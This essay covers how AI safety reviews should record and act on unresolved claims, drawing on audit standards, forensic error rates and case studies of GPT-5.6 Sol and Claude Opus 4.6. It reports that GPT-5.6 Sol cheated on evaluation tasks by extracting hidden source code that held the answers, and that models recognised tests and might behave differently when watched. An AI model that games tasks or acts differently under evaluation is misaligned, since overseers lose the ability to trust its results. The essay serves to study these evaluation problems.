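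In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from judges accepting wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is the more valuable improvement for a safety review, where wrongly approving something does the most harm. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

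Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairings with a gain from those without. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. In the pairings without a gain, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The researchers derived both conditions from the same five pairings and present them as a hypothesis. A company can test both on its own cases with known answers before relying on debate. It can probably leave out the rebuttals, since removing them made no measurable difference to the judges.

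If the critic produces an input that makes a program crash, the supervisor can run the program on that input and fail the claim without trusting the critic. If the critic finds nothing, that is weak evidence for the claim unless she knows how often the critic misses real flaws. Two copies of one model may also miss the same flaws. On the pathogen claim, a critic could point out that the laboratory trial was too small, but many of its objections would be about virology, and the engineer could not check those.

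### Repeated small checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure that, unlike debate, can give a guarantee about the next claim, if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. In one example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and compares it with fixed records. She accepts the schedule once the passed checks reach a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails. She also rejects it if she runs out of rounds. In a safety review, running out of rounds should count as a withheld verdict, because no check has failed.

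If every check has at least a probability d of exposing a false claim, and she chooses the checks independently and carries them out correctly, then

P(a false claim passes n checks) ≤ (1 − d)ⁿ

If each check has a one-half chance of catching a wrong answer, five independent checks reduce the probability of missing it to about 3%. Freivalds' test for matrix products is a classic example. To check that A times B equals C, the supervisor picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes at most half the time. For 100-by-100 matrices, one test takes about 30,000 multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a million.

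The method is less useful when d is small. If a schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, d is 1/100, and the organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the probability of missing the error below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work. Random checks save effort only when a false claim must be wrong in many places, or when someone has devised a test that spreads a single error across them.

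Unlike a calibrated threshold, this guarantee needs no set of known cases, and it applies to each claim separately, whatever strategy the AI system uses to persuade the supervisor. The bound comes from the structure of the task, so it holds only when the task has that structure. The chance that fifty random biology questions would expose a model's dangerous knowledge is unknown, so satisfactory answers to all of them would not yield a bound for the pathogen claim.

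A true claim can also fail if the system answers a legitimate question badly or the supervisor makes a mistake. If each round goes well 98% of the time, a true claim has about a 90% chance of surviving five rounds, but only a 67% chance of surviving twenty. Adding rounds therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones, even before the supervisor gets tired. Nobody has yet measured these rates for this procedure with people. In the original simulations, one language model questioned another, and the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and models.

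Breaking up a claim adds a risk if each reviewer sees only one part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which people judged single steps of an argument. They flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The whole may also be unsound even when every part is sound. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in an isolated chat may still enable harm when software links many of its actions together. Someone must therefore review the reasoning that connects the parts, which may be harder to check than any of the parts themselves.

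### Four levels of access

A supervisor who lacks access has to decide how much to ask for. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
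|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, filters on or off, and limited internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need skilled prompting to reveal; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to model internals, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
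| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

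The engineer can choose a level based on what she suspects is wrong with the file. If she suspects that the safety team overlooked a capability that a standard test would reveal, AAL-1 may be enough. If she suspects that the team reported only the favourable tests, she needs AAL-2, because its auditors rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and interview staff. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. If she suspects that the company is hiding a more dangerous model, she needs AAL-3 or AAL-4.

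She may be unable to get what she needs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. They are open about what each level misses, which counts in the scheme's favour, but nobody has yet shown that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would work as described.

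A high level of access also does not guarantee an answer. An auditor with full access to the company could confirm that the safety team reported the laboratory trial honestly, but the trial would still have had only nine successes. At AAL-1, a typical conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a dangerous capability. A company that claims this rules out the capability has overstated what its auditor found.

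### When the last reviewer cannot verify the claim

A claim may eventually reach someone who has the necessary expertise and access but still cannot settle it. The virologist should then look for a narrower claim that the evidence does support. He may be able to confirm that the model gave no useful help on five named laboratory tasks under stated conditions. The executive can use that finding, as long as nobody reports it as confirmation of the original claim.

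Escalation may end with a small committee, which also needs a deadline. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof may keep a faulty one out of circulation, but it leaves five people to do work that hundreds of specialists could share, and outsiders cannot judge the claim in the meantime.

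The virologist should send an unresolved claim back to the engineer, or on to another expert of the same kind, only if the next review would have new evidence, wider access or a different method. Otherwise, he should return the claim to the executive as unresolved and name the evidence that would settle it. He should not pass it on simply because nobody wants final responsibility for it.

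## Recording an unresolved claim so that it does not count as a pass

Suppose the virologist returns the pathogen claim to the executive as unresolved. Other people will copy his answer into a release checklist, a spreadsheet and a summary for the board, and few of them will have read the file. In any of these copies, someone can mistakenly record the withheld verdict as an approval.

### How "unresolved" turns into "passed"

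This can happen in at least four ways:

- The form has only two boxes. A checklist asks whether the review found a dangerous capability. The engineer truthfully ticks "no", because the tests turned up nothing, and the next reader concludes that the model is safe. The form needs a third box for claims that the review could not settle.
- Someone reads silence as consent. A manager writes that the release will go ahead unless a reviewer objects by Friday. A reviewer who is still waiting for the laboratory records has nothing to object to yet, so she does not reply. The manager should require an answer from every reviewer and accept "unable to determine" as one.
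- An average leaves out missing values. Spreadsheets usually skip blank cells when they calculate an average, so a claim with no result disappears from the score.
- A summary loses the caveat. The virologist writes that the trial found no sign of useful help but was too small to rule it out. A manager keeps only the first half for the board, and the press office shortens it to "no useful help".

### The pass rate when some claims are unresolved

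Suppose reviewers assess 40 claims about a model. They verify 34, fail 2 and leave 4 unresolved. The company can then calculate three pass rates:

| Treatment of the 4 unresolved claims | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 34 ÷ 36 | 94% |
| Counted as not passed | 34 ÷ 40 | 85% |
| Counted as passed | 38 ÷ 40 | 95% |

The 94% figure is accurate for the claims that received a verdict. It is a good estimate for all 40 only if the unresolved claims would pass about as often as the others, which is doubtful because reviewers are more likely to get stuck on difficult claims. The 85% figure is the share of all 40 that reviewers verified, but a reader could easily think the other 15% failed, when only 5% did.

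An accurate report gives the pass rate as a range. If the 36 existing verdicts are right, between 85% and 95% of the claims would pass once all were settled. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance on diagnostic tests that amounts to the same approach. The lower bound is the error rate with inconclusive results counted as correct, and the upper bound is the error rate with them counted as incorrect. Such a range covers every way the open cases could turn out but, unlike a confidence interval, makes no allowance for chance.

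Leaving out unresolved claims also rewards a claimant for making bad claims hard to check. If the safety team had withheld the evidence that led reviewers to fail two claims, those claims would also have been unresolved, and the reported pass rate would have risen from 94% to 100% (34 of 34). The lower end of the range would have stayed at 85% while the upper end rose to 100%, so a company that sets a target should apply it to the lower end. But it should not judge its reviewers by that figure, because they could raise it by passing doubtful claims.

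A percentage also weights all claims equally. The report should name the four unresolved claims beside the range, since one of them may be the pathogen claim. An executive who needs every claim to be true can then use the list instead of the percentage.

### What auditors write when they cannot check the accounts

Financial auditors have fixed wording for this situation. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to people who rely on them. If she cannot give a clean opinion, she follows IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Her choice of opinion depends on whether she found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the effects could spread:

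| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if it goes beyond specific items in the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps this definition and the same three opinions.

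In the IAASB's examples, a company that overvalues its inventory receives a qualified opinion, while one that leaves a subsidiary out of its accounts receives an adverse opinion because the omission affects many of the figures. An auditor can also disclaim an opinion when evidence is missing about a single item, if the possible effects are pervasive. The pathogen claim could likewise depend on one missing experiment, even if the rest of the file is complete.

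An auditor's adverse opinion corresponds to a fail in an AI review, and a disclaimer corresponds to a withheld verdict. A qualified opinion is closest to a pass with a stated exception. "Qualified" would be a poor term to borrow, because it covers both errors the auditor found and gaps in the evidence that she could not fill. She distinguishes them only by writing "except for the effects" for an error and "except for the possible effects" for a gap, and a hurried reader may miss the extra word.

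The rules on wording are more useful. The IAASB tells auditors not to write "subject to" in a qualified opinion because the phrase is not "sufficiently clear or forceful". For a disclaimer, the rules are stricter:

- The auditor must use the heading "Disclaimer of Opinion", state that she expresses no opinion, and explain why she could not obtain the evidence.
- She may not write that she has audited the accounts, only that the company engaged her to do so.
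- She may not give a clean opinion on individual parts of the accounts in the same report, because this would contradict the disclaimer.
- She must normally leave out the section on key audit matters, which describes the issues that mattered most in the audit. Including it could make the accounts seem more credible than they are.
- She must still report any other problem that would have required her to modify her opinion.

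A company that publishes AI safety reviews could adopt most of these rules. If outside virologists withheld a verdict, the company should not write that "independent experts reviewed the model" without adding that they reached no conclusion. It also should not put a single line about the unresolved claim after forty pages of successful tests.

The virologist can follow both the ban on partial clean opinions and the advice to look for a narrower claim that the evidence supports, although the two seem to conflict. If he gives his statement about five named laboratory tasks its own record and its own verdict, nobody can mistake it for partial approval of the original claim.

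The standard also covers what an auditor does when a company obstructs her. She first asks the managers to remove the obstacle. If they refuse, she tells the people who oversee them and looks for another way to obtain the evidence. If she finds none and the possible effects are pervasive, she withdraws from the audit where she can, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. A reviewer who cannot get the laboratory records should similarly inform someone above the manager who refused, and record whom she told.

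### How forensic scientists count inconclusive findings

Forensic scientists still disagree about how to count a withheld verdict, although auditors have agreed on what to call one. A firearms examiner compares marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. She reports an identification if she concludes that they did, an elimination if she concludes that they did not, and an inconclusive finding if she reaches neither conclusion.

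Chapnick and colleagues (2020) tested 76 examiners on three-dimensional measurements of such marks. In 693 comparisons of items from different sources, the examiners made 3 false identifications and 436 correct eliminations, and were inconclusive 254 times. The error rate depends almost entirely on what happens to those 254:

| Treatment of inconclusive findings | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
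| Counted as correct | 3 ÷ 693 | 0.4% |
| Left out | 3 ÷ 439 | 0.7% |
| Counted as errors | 257 ÷ 693 | 37% |

An inconclusive finding that stays in the denominator lowers the error rate just as a correct answer would. Researchers who defend the lowest figure may still say that they do not treat inconclusive findings as correct, as Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) do for their handwriting study in *Reply to Kukucka*. They note that such findings do not raise their rate of correct answers either. Reporting the error rate and the rate of correct answers together removes the ambiguity. In the firearms study, examiners were wrong 0.4% of the time and right 63% of the time, so a reader can see that the remaining 37% of answers were neither.

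Examiners were also almost five times as likely to reach an inconclusive finding when the items came from different sources (37% of comparisons) as when they came from the same source (8%, or 38 of 491). In a criminal case, an inconclusive finding would therefore be weak evidence in favour of a suspect whose gun the police had tested.

In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues found a similar pattern and recommended that prosecutors disclose inconclusive results to the defence. Yet Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may present such results as evidence of guilt. Without the underlying counts, a jury could not tell whether an inconclusive result supports guilt or innocence.

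#### Errors by the examiner and failures of the process

*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) partly reconciles the opposing views. An examiner who reports an inconclusive finding has not made an error, because the profession's rules allow it, but the process has failed to answer the question. On this view, the firearms study's 0.4% figure measures mistakes by examiners, and its 37% figure measures failures of the whole process.

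Hofmann and colleagues also found large differences between regions with different training and reporting norms. CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre associated with their work, attributes part of the variation to laboratory policy. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not let examiners eliminate a gun based on its individual marks unless they have the gun. An examiner there may be convinced that two bullets came from different guns and still have to report the result as inconclusive.

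Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, are more suspicious of inconclusive findings. They would ideally use objective measurements and statistical algorithms to decide which ones are errors. Until that is possible, they want researchers to treat all of them as potential errors and to estimate error rates with blind tests, in which examiners do not know that a case is a test. Examiners who know they are being tested might decline hard comparisons that they would decide in ordinary work, much as an AI model with evaluation awareness might behave differently in a test.

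Their concern matters most when inconclusive findings are common. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons and estimated false-positive rates below 1%. But according to *A call for open science in forensics*, well over 40% of the comparisons in that study, known as Ames II, were inconclusive. An examiner who declines more of the hard comparisons will usually have a lower error rate, like the reviewer who judges one easy claim and abstains on 99.

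#### Separating difficult cases from cautious examiners

Luby and Kadane try to work out how many inconclusive findings are due to the examiners. Suppose eight examiners each make the same four comparisons and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners decline everything and the other six decline nothing, the examiners explain the pattern. If all eight decline the same comparison and decide the other three, the comparison explains it. For real data, which fall between these extremes, Luby and Kadane calculate

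Share due to examiners = examiner variance ÷ (examiner variance + item variance)

The examiner variance measures how much examiners differ in their tendency to decline, and the item variance measures how much items differ in how often people decline them. For bullets from different guns in the Monson study, a statistical model gave an examiner variance of 9.05 and an item variance of 1.37, so examiners accounted for 87% of the total. This calculation covers only examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun because of its individual marks. Adding that 87% share of the inconclusive findings to the actual errors gives a "failure rate" of 50.7%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.8%. In a fingerprint study, the same method raised the rate for different-source prints from 0.1% to about 4%.

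Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*, welcomes the attention to patterns but doubts the new rate. He argues that an inconclusive finding is an examiner's report, not a property of the bullets, and makes no statement that could be false. If no single inconclusive finding can be an error, he asks, how can a share of them become errors when added up? Luby and Kadane chose the term "failure rate" to avoid implying that these findings are errors, but Biedermann expects the distinction to confuse people who use the figures.

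His objection affects the adjusted rate more than the method of comparing reviewers, which also works for AI judges. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ten judges read identical evidence for 215 claims that had a definite answer. The least cautious judge left 17 undecided and the most cautious left 82. Undecided verdicts also depended on the claim. All ten judges decided 76 of the claims, while at least seven left each of another 26 undecided. A company with similar data should check the claims that most judges leave undecided for missing evidence, and separately ask why one judge declines so much more often than another.

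#### Following a method and the method's performance

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) propose to stop scoring inconclusive findings as right or wrong. They are researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but wrote for themselves, not the agency. They distinguish method conformance, which is whether the examiner followed the procedure, from method performance, which is how well the procedure tells same-source items from different-source items. An inconclusive finding is appropriate if the procedure called for it and inappropriate if the evidence met the criteria for a definite answer.

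To describe performance, they recommend publishing the full set of results. Two of their invented methods show why:

| Method and true source | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method A, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method B, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method B, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods wrongly identify 1% of different-source items and wrongly exclude 1% of same-source items. These error rates do not show that Method A is four times as likely to be inconclusive when the sources differ as when they are the same, and that the reverse is true of Method B.

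This approach suits AI reviews better than any single error rate. A company can publish how often its reviewers passed, failed and declined true test claims, and how often they did each with false ones. If they mostly decline false claims, a withheld verdict is itself a reason to doubt the claim. The company can also check whether a reviewer followed the procedure on a real claim before anyone knows whether the claim is true.

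It can do so only if it wrote down its criteria for a pass, a fail and an abstention before the review. Conformance alone also proves little, because reviewers could follow a procedure that told them to decline everything. The table of results would show that such a procedure is useless.

### Publishing a measurement without endorsing it

METR had a similar choice to make in June 2026 about the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its three time horizons for the model each treat these attempts differently:

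| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three results and called none of them robust. If it had published only the result of its standard method, readers would have seen a fairly ordinary confidence interval and no sign that the result depended on the scoring. Leaving out the cheating attempts was no more neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

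METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader can therefore accept these judgments without believing any of the three time horizons, or dispute the evidence for them without arguing about how to score cheating.

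About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than "Critical". That is a stronger claim than the one METR had assessed. A company that cites an outside evaluation to support a claim should therefore quote the exact claim the evaluator assessed.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If an evaluator under such an agreement published nothing, an outsider could not tell whether it had found no problem, reached no verdict or lost permission to publish. A record of an outside evaluation should therefore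 state who could have blocked publication.

### When a rule overrides the judge

A later step in the system can withhold a verdict that the supervisor has reached. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes an automated system in which a small AI judge assessed 293 claims and a set of rules could then replace its verdict with "not enough information". The system gave that answer for 33 claims that had a definite answer, even though the judge had received all the reference evidence. The judge had abstained on 15 of these, and the rules had overridden its verdict on the other 18.

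Some of these interventions were sensible. In five cases, the judge concluded in its reasoning that a claim was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule that compared the verdict with the judge's assessment of the evidence caught these contradictions. The rule could only replace the verdict with an abstention, even though the reasoning contained the right answer.

Another rule required an extra check on claims that reported what someone had said. It searched for words such as "said" and "declared", and in one case it matched the noun "states" as if it were a verb. It also selected a claim that officials had "declared" the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County by a certain date. The judge had correctly rejected this claim, but the extra check withheld the verdict.

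That last case shows how a fail can become a pass in two steps. A rule first changes the fail to "unresolved", and then a form with only two boxes, or an average that skips blanks, turns "unresolved" into a pass. Neither step looks like an approval to the person who designed it.

Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed ten correct verdicts, turned five wrong verdicts into correct abstentions, and did not affect accuracy in the other nine. These results come from one small model, so they do not show that overrides usually cause most abstentions. In the separate comparison of ten judges, rules accounted for only 85 of 476 abstentions on claims with a definite answer.

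A company should therefore keep the judge's original verdict, the final result and the name of any rule that changed it. It should also record technical failures separately, as this study did, because a judge that crashed has not evaluated the evidence. The remedy depends on why the claim is unresolved. For example, sending a claim to a virologist wastes time if the judge had already settled it and a badly written rule removed the verdict.

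Human reviews need the same entry. Like the firearms examiner whose laboratory forbids certain eliminations, a reviewer may reach a conclusion that company policy does not let her report. If a manager or lawyer changes her "fail" to "unresolved", the record should show her original answer, who changed it and why.

### A model record

The engineer could record the pathogen claim as follows. The details are invented, apart from the results of the published studies:

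| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Unresolved. The reviewers express no verdict on this claim. |
| Claim | Version 4.2, with its public filters on, raises a novice's chance of completing the laboratory workflow by less than half. |
| Evidence seen | A trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants, in which the ratio of success rates had a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62; a study in which AI improved novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems; the safety team's file of 3 March. |
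| Evidence missing | Any laboratory trial of version 4.2. The safety team's raw test logs, which the engineer requested on 5 March and has not received. |
| Reason | The decisive evidence does not exist. The published trial was too small and tested older models. |
| Changes to the reviewers' answers | None. The engineer and the virologist both abstained. |
| What would resolve it | A trial of version 4.2. The claim passes if the whole 95% interval for the ratio is below 1.5 and fails if the whole interval is above 1.5. |
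| Owner | A named manager outside the safety team, who must obtain the evidence or report that the company will not pay for it. |
| Default | No public release while the claim is unresolved. The executive set this on 2 March, before the review began. |
| Expiry date | 1 June, or earlier if the model, its tools or its filters change. |

The reason a claim is unresolved belongs in a separate field from the missing evidence, because a file can lack many things that would not change the answer. For example, adding missing raw logs would not resolve a claim that still needs a suitable trial.

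The entry on what would resolve the claim has to be specific enough for someone to estimate the cost, which "a larger trial" is not. If both groups succeeded at the rate of the internet-only group in the published trial, it would still take roughly 1,300 participants to bring the upper limit of the interval down to 1.5. An owner who sees that number may decide to fund the trial, look for a more sensitive test or ask the safety team for a narrower claim. Without it, the record could list a study that nobody intends to run.

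The record has an expiry date because people get used to an open question. When it expires on 1 June, the claim does not become a pass. The owner must either close the record with new evidence or renew it and explain why the evidence is still missing. The executive should see how many times the record has been renewed, because a claim on its fourth renewal may be one that nobody is trying to resolve.

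Finally, the engineer should write a one-sentence summary for others to copy: "Reviewers could not determine whether version 4.2 gives novices useful help, because nobody has run an adequate trial." Anyone who summarises the review should use that sentence unchanged and link it to the full record. If she leaves the summary to someone else, they may well shorten it to "no evidence of useful help".

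## What to do with a model or decision while a claim is unresolved

The record for version 4.2 bars a public release while the pathogen claim is unresolved. The executive chose this default before the review began, but he had other options:

- Block. Nobody outside the company uses the model until reviewers settle the claim.
- Restrict. The company releases the model with a filter on biology questions, or only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.
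- Proceed with conditions. Everyone gets the model, but the company monitors its use, sets a date for the missing trial and names the findings that would make it withdraw the model.

If a company never discusses what to do with a model while a claim is unresolved, and its release schedule does not mention such claims, it releases the model on the planned date by default.

### Harm, reversibility and delay

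In the pathogen example, releasing a dangerous model costs 100 and holding back a safe one costs 10. Suppose a filter would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, but would cost 2 in lost usefulness if the model is safe. If p is again the probability that the safety team's claim is false, the options compare like this:

| Option | Expected loss | Loss at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100p | 20 |
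| Release with the filter | 10p + 2(1 − p) | 3.6 |
| Block | 10(1 − p) | 8 |

The filtered release is best whenever p is between about 0.02 and 0.44, a range wide enough to help an executive whose reviewers cannot estimate p. But if the filter prevents only half of the harm, the filtered release's expected loss at p = 0.20 rises to 11.6 and blocking becomes the better choice. The executive therefore has to know how well the filter works. That is usually easier to check than the original claim, because testers can attack the filter and count how often they get through, although a determined outsider may get through more often.

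Proceeding with conditions makes sense only if the company would notice the harm and could still stop it. The company can withdraw within hours a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. Withdrawing a model also does not erase instructions that a user has already saved. A fault in a software patch may show up within a day, but someone preparing a pathogen could work unnoticed for months.

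The longer a company blocks a model, the more it loses. If a trial will settle the claim in eight weeks, the company loses eight weeks of use. If nobody has agreed to pay for a trial, a "temporary" block has no end date, and the executive should count the full loss from never releasing the model.

### How courts decide when the facts stay uncertain

Courts often have to decide a case without knowing what happened, so they assign a burden of proof, which determines who loses if doubt remains. Lord Hoffmann explained the rule in *Re B* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, then the highest British court. A judge must find that a disputed event happened or that it did not. If she cannot tell, the party with the burden has failed to prove it, and she must treat the event as not having happened.

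An earlier case concerned the *Popi M*, a cargo ship that sank in calm weather off Algeria in 1976 after water entered through a hole in its side. To collect on their insurance, the owners had to prove that a danger covered by the policy had sunk it, and they suggested a collision with a submerged submarine. The trial judge thought this extremely improbable but accepted it because he had no better explanation. In 1985 the House of Lords reversed his decision, holding that he could have found the owners' case unproved instead of choosing between unconvincing explanations. The owners lost, although nobody had established why the ship sank.

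Courts also need a standard of proof, which is how sure the judge or jury must be. In most civil cases the claim only has to be more likely true than not, which is reasonable if a mistake in either direction does about the same harm. Criminal courts require much more certainty. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The pathogen example has the same ratio of losses, so if the only options are an open release and a block, the executive should release the model only if the claim is at least 91% likely to be true.

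The developer should normally bear the burden of proof for a safety claim, because it has the model, the logs and the money for a trial, and it wants to release the model. If the burden fell on the reviewer, the developer could get approval by withholding evidence.

While a claim about a model is unresolved, a company only needs to decide what to do with the model, and should leave the finding open. It can block version 4.2 without recording that the model helps novices, and lift the block if better evidence arrives. A court, by contrast, turns doubt into a finding because it has to end the dispute.

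### Claude Opus 4.6: two claims without a clear verdict

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, outside testers had not settled whether it was hiding harmful goals, and Anthropic's benchmarks could not show whether the model could automate AI research.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tried to assess the model's goals, using early versions it received on 24 and 26 January. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals match its developer's intentions, without substantial further experiments. Because these would have taken significant time, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. It co-wrote a summary stating that its testing should not count as evidence for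 or against the model's alignment.

This is an unusually clear withheld verdict because it includes the reason and prevents Anthropic from citing the preliminary tests as a pass. It leaves out how much more time Apollo needed. The release came ten days after Apollo received the second version, so the schedule may have mattered as much as the evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a different approach to the same difficulty. It reported a narrow finding and warned that the model might behave differently outside a test. In three working days of testing, the institute found no attempts by the model to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time.

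The claim about research automation concerned Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. In one task, the model used an experimental set of tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

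Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of better tools, the model was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. It reports that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, so no positive answers remained.

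Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone". It released the model under ASL-3, the safeguards it already used for the model's predecessor.

### Anthropic's grounds and METR's review

Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 had, and a written case explaining the main risks from a misaligned model and how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on subjective judgments of capability.

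The result was Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which puts the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". The argument has four parts:

- Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to develop dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. Anthropic relies partly on its experience with Opus 4.5, which many people had used without warning signs of this.
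- Anthropic's own assessment of the model found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
- The model's limited ability to carry out long plans or reason in secret would make serious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

Anthropic does not think any of the first three claims is enough on its own. None of the four claims depends on a verdict from Apollo, which is presumably why the release could go ahead without one.

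METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion but finds significant weaknesses in the reasoning. METR was uncertain about the third claim. It thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without supervision.

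METR doubted that a survey of 16 employees would reliably catch a dangerous new capability, and said the follow-up might have put pressure on the five who had answered yes. Even without pressure, contacting only those five could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Anthropic could have questioned all 16 again, or asked an outsider to do it. METR believed that tests that could set an upper limit were still feasible.

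METR's agreement also relied on evidence that nobody had on the release date. Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February and a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March. By then the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record. Its review therefore supports keeping the model available in March more strongly than it supports releasing it in February. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR reports that it made only one change at Anthropic's request, rephrasing a minor point.

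### Whether the missing verdicts changed anything

Several critics thought Anthropic had proceeded as if its tests had given a clear answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company had to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, not merely judge it unlikely. He also objects to the survey question, because all 16 employees would have answered no even if each had put the probability at 40%. He quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development temporarily. Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but the process behind it was close to breaking down.

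Anthropic had the security and wrote the case that the research automation threshold required, so it did much of what it would have done if the model had crossed that threshold. The charge that nothing changed is therefore too strong. But the safeguard was weaker than it looks, because Anthropic published the case only after the launch, when it could no longer affect the decision to release.

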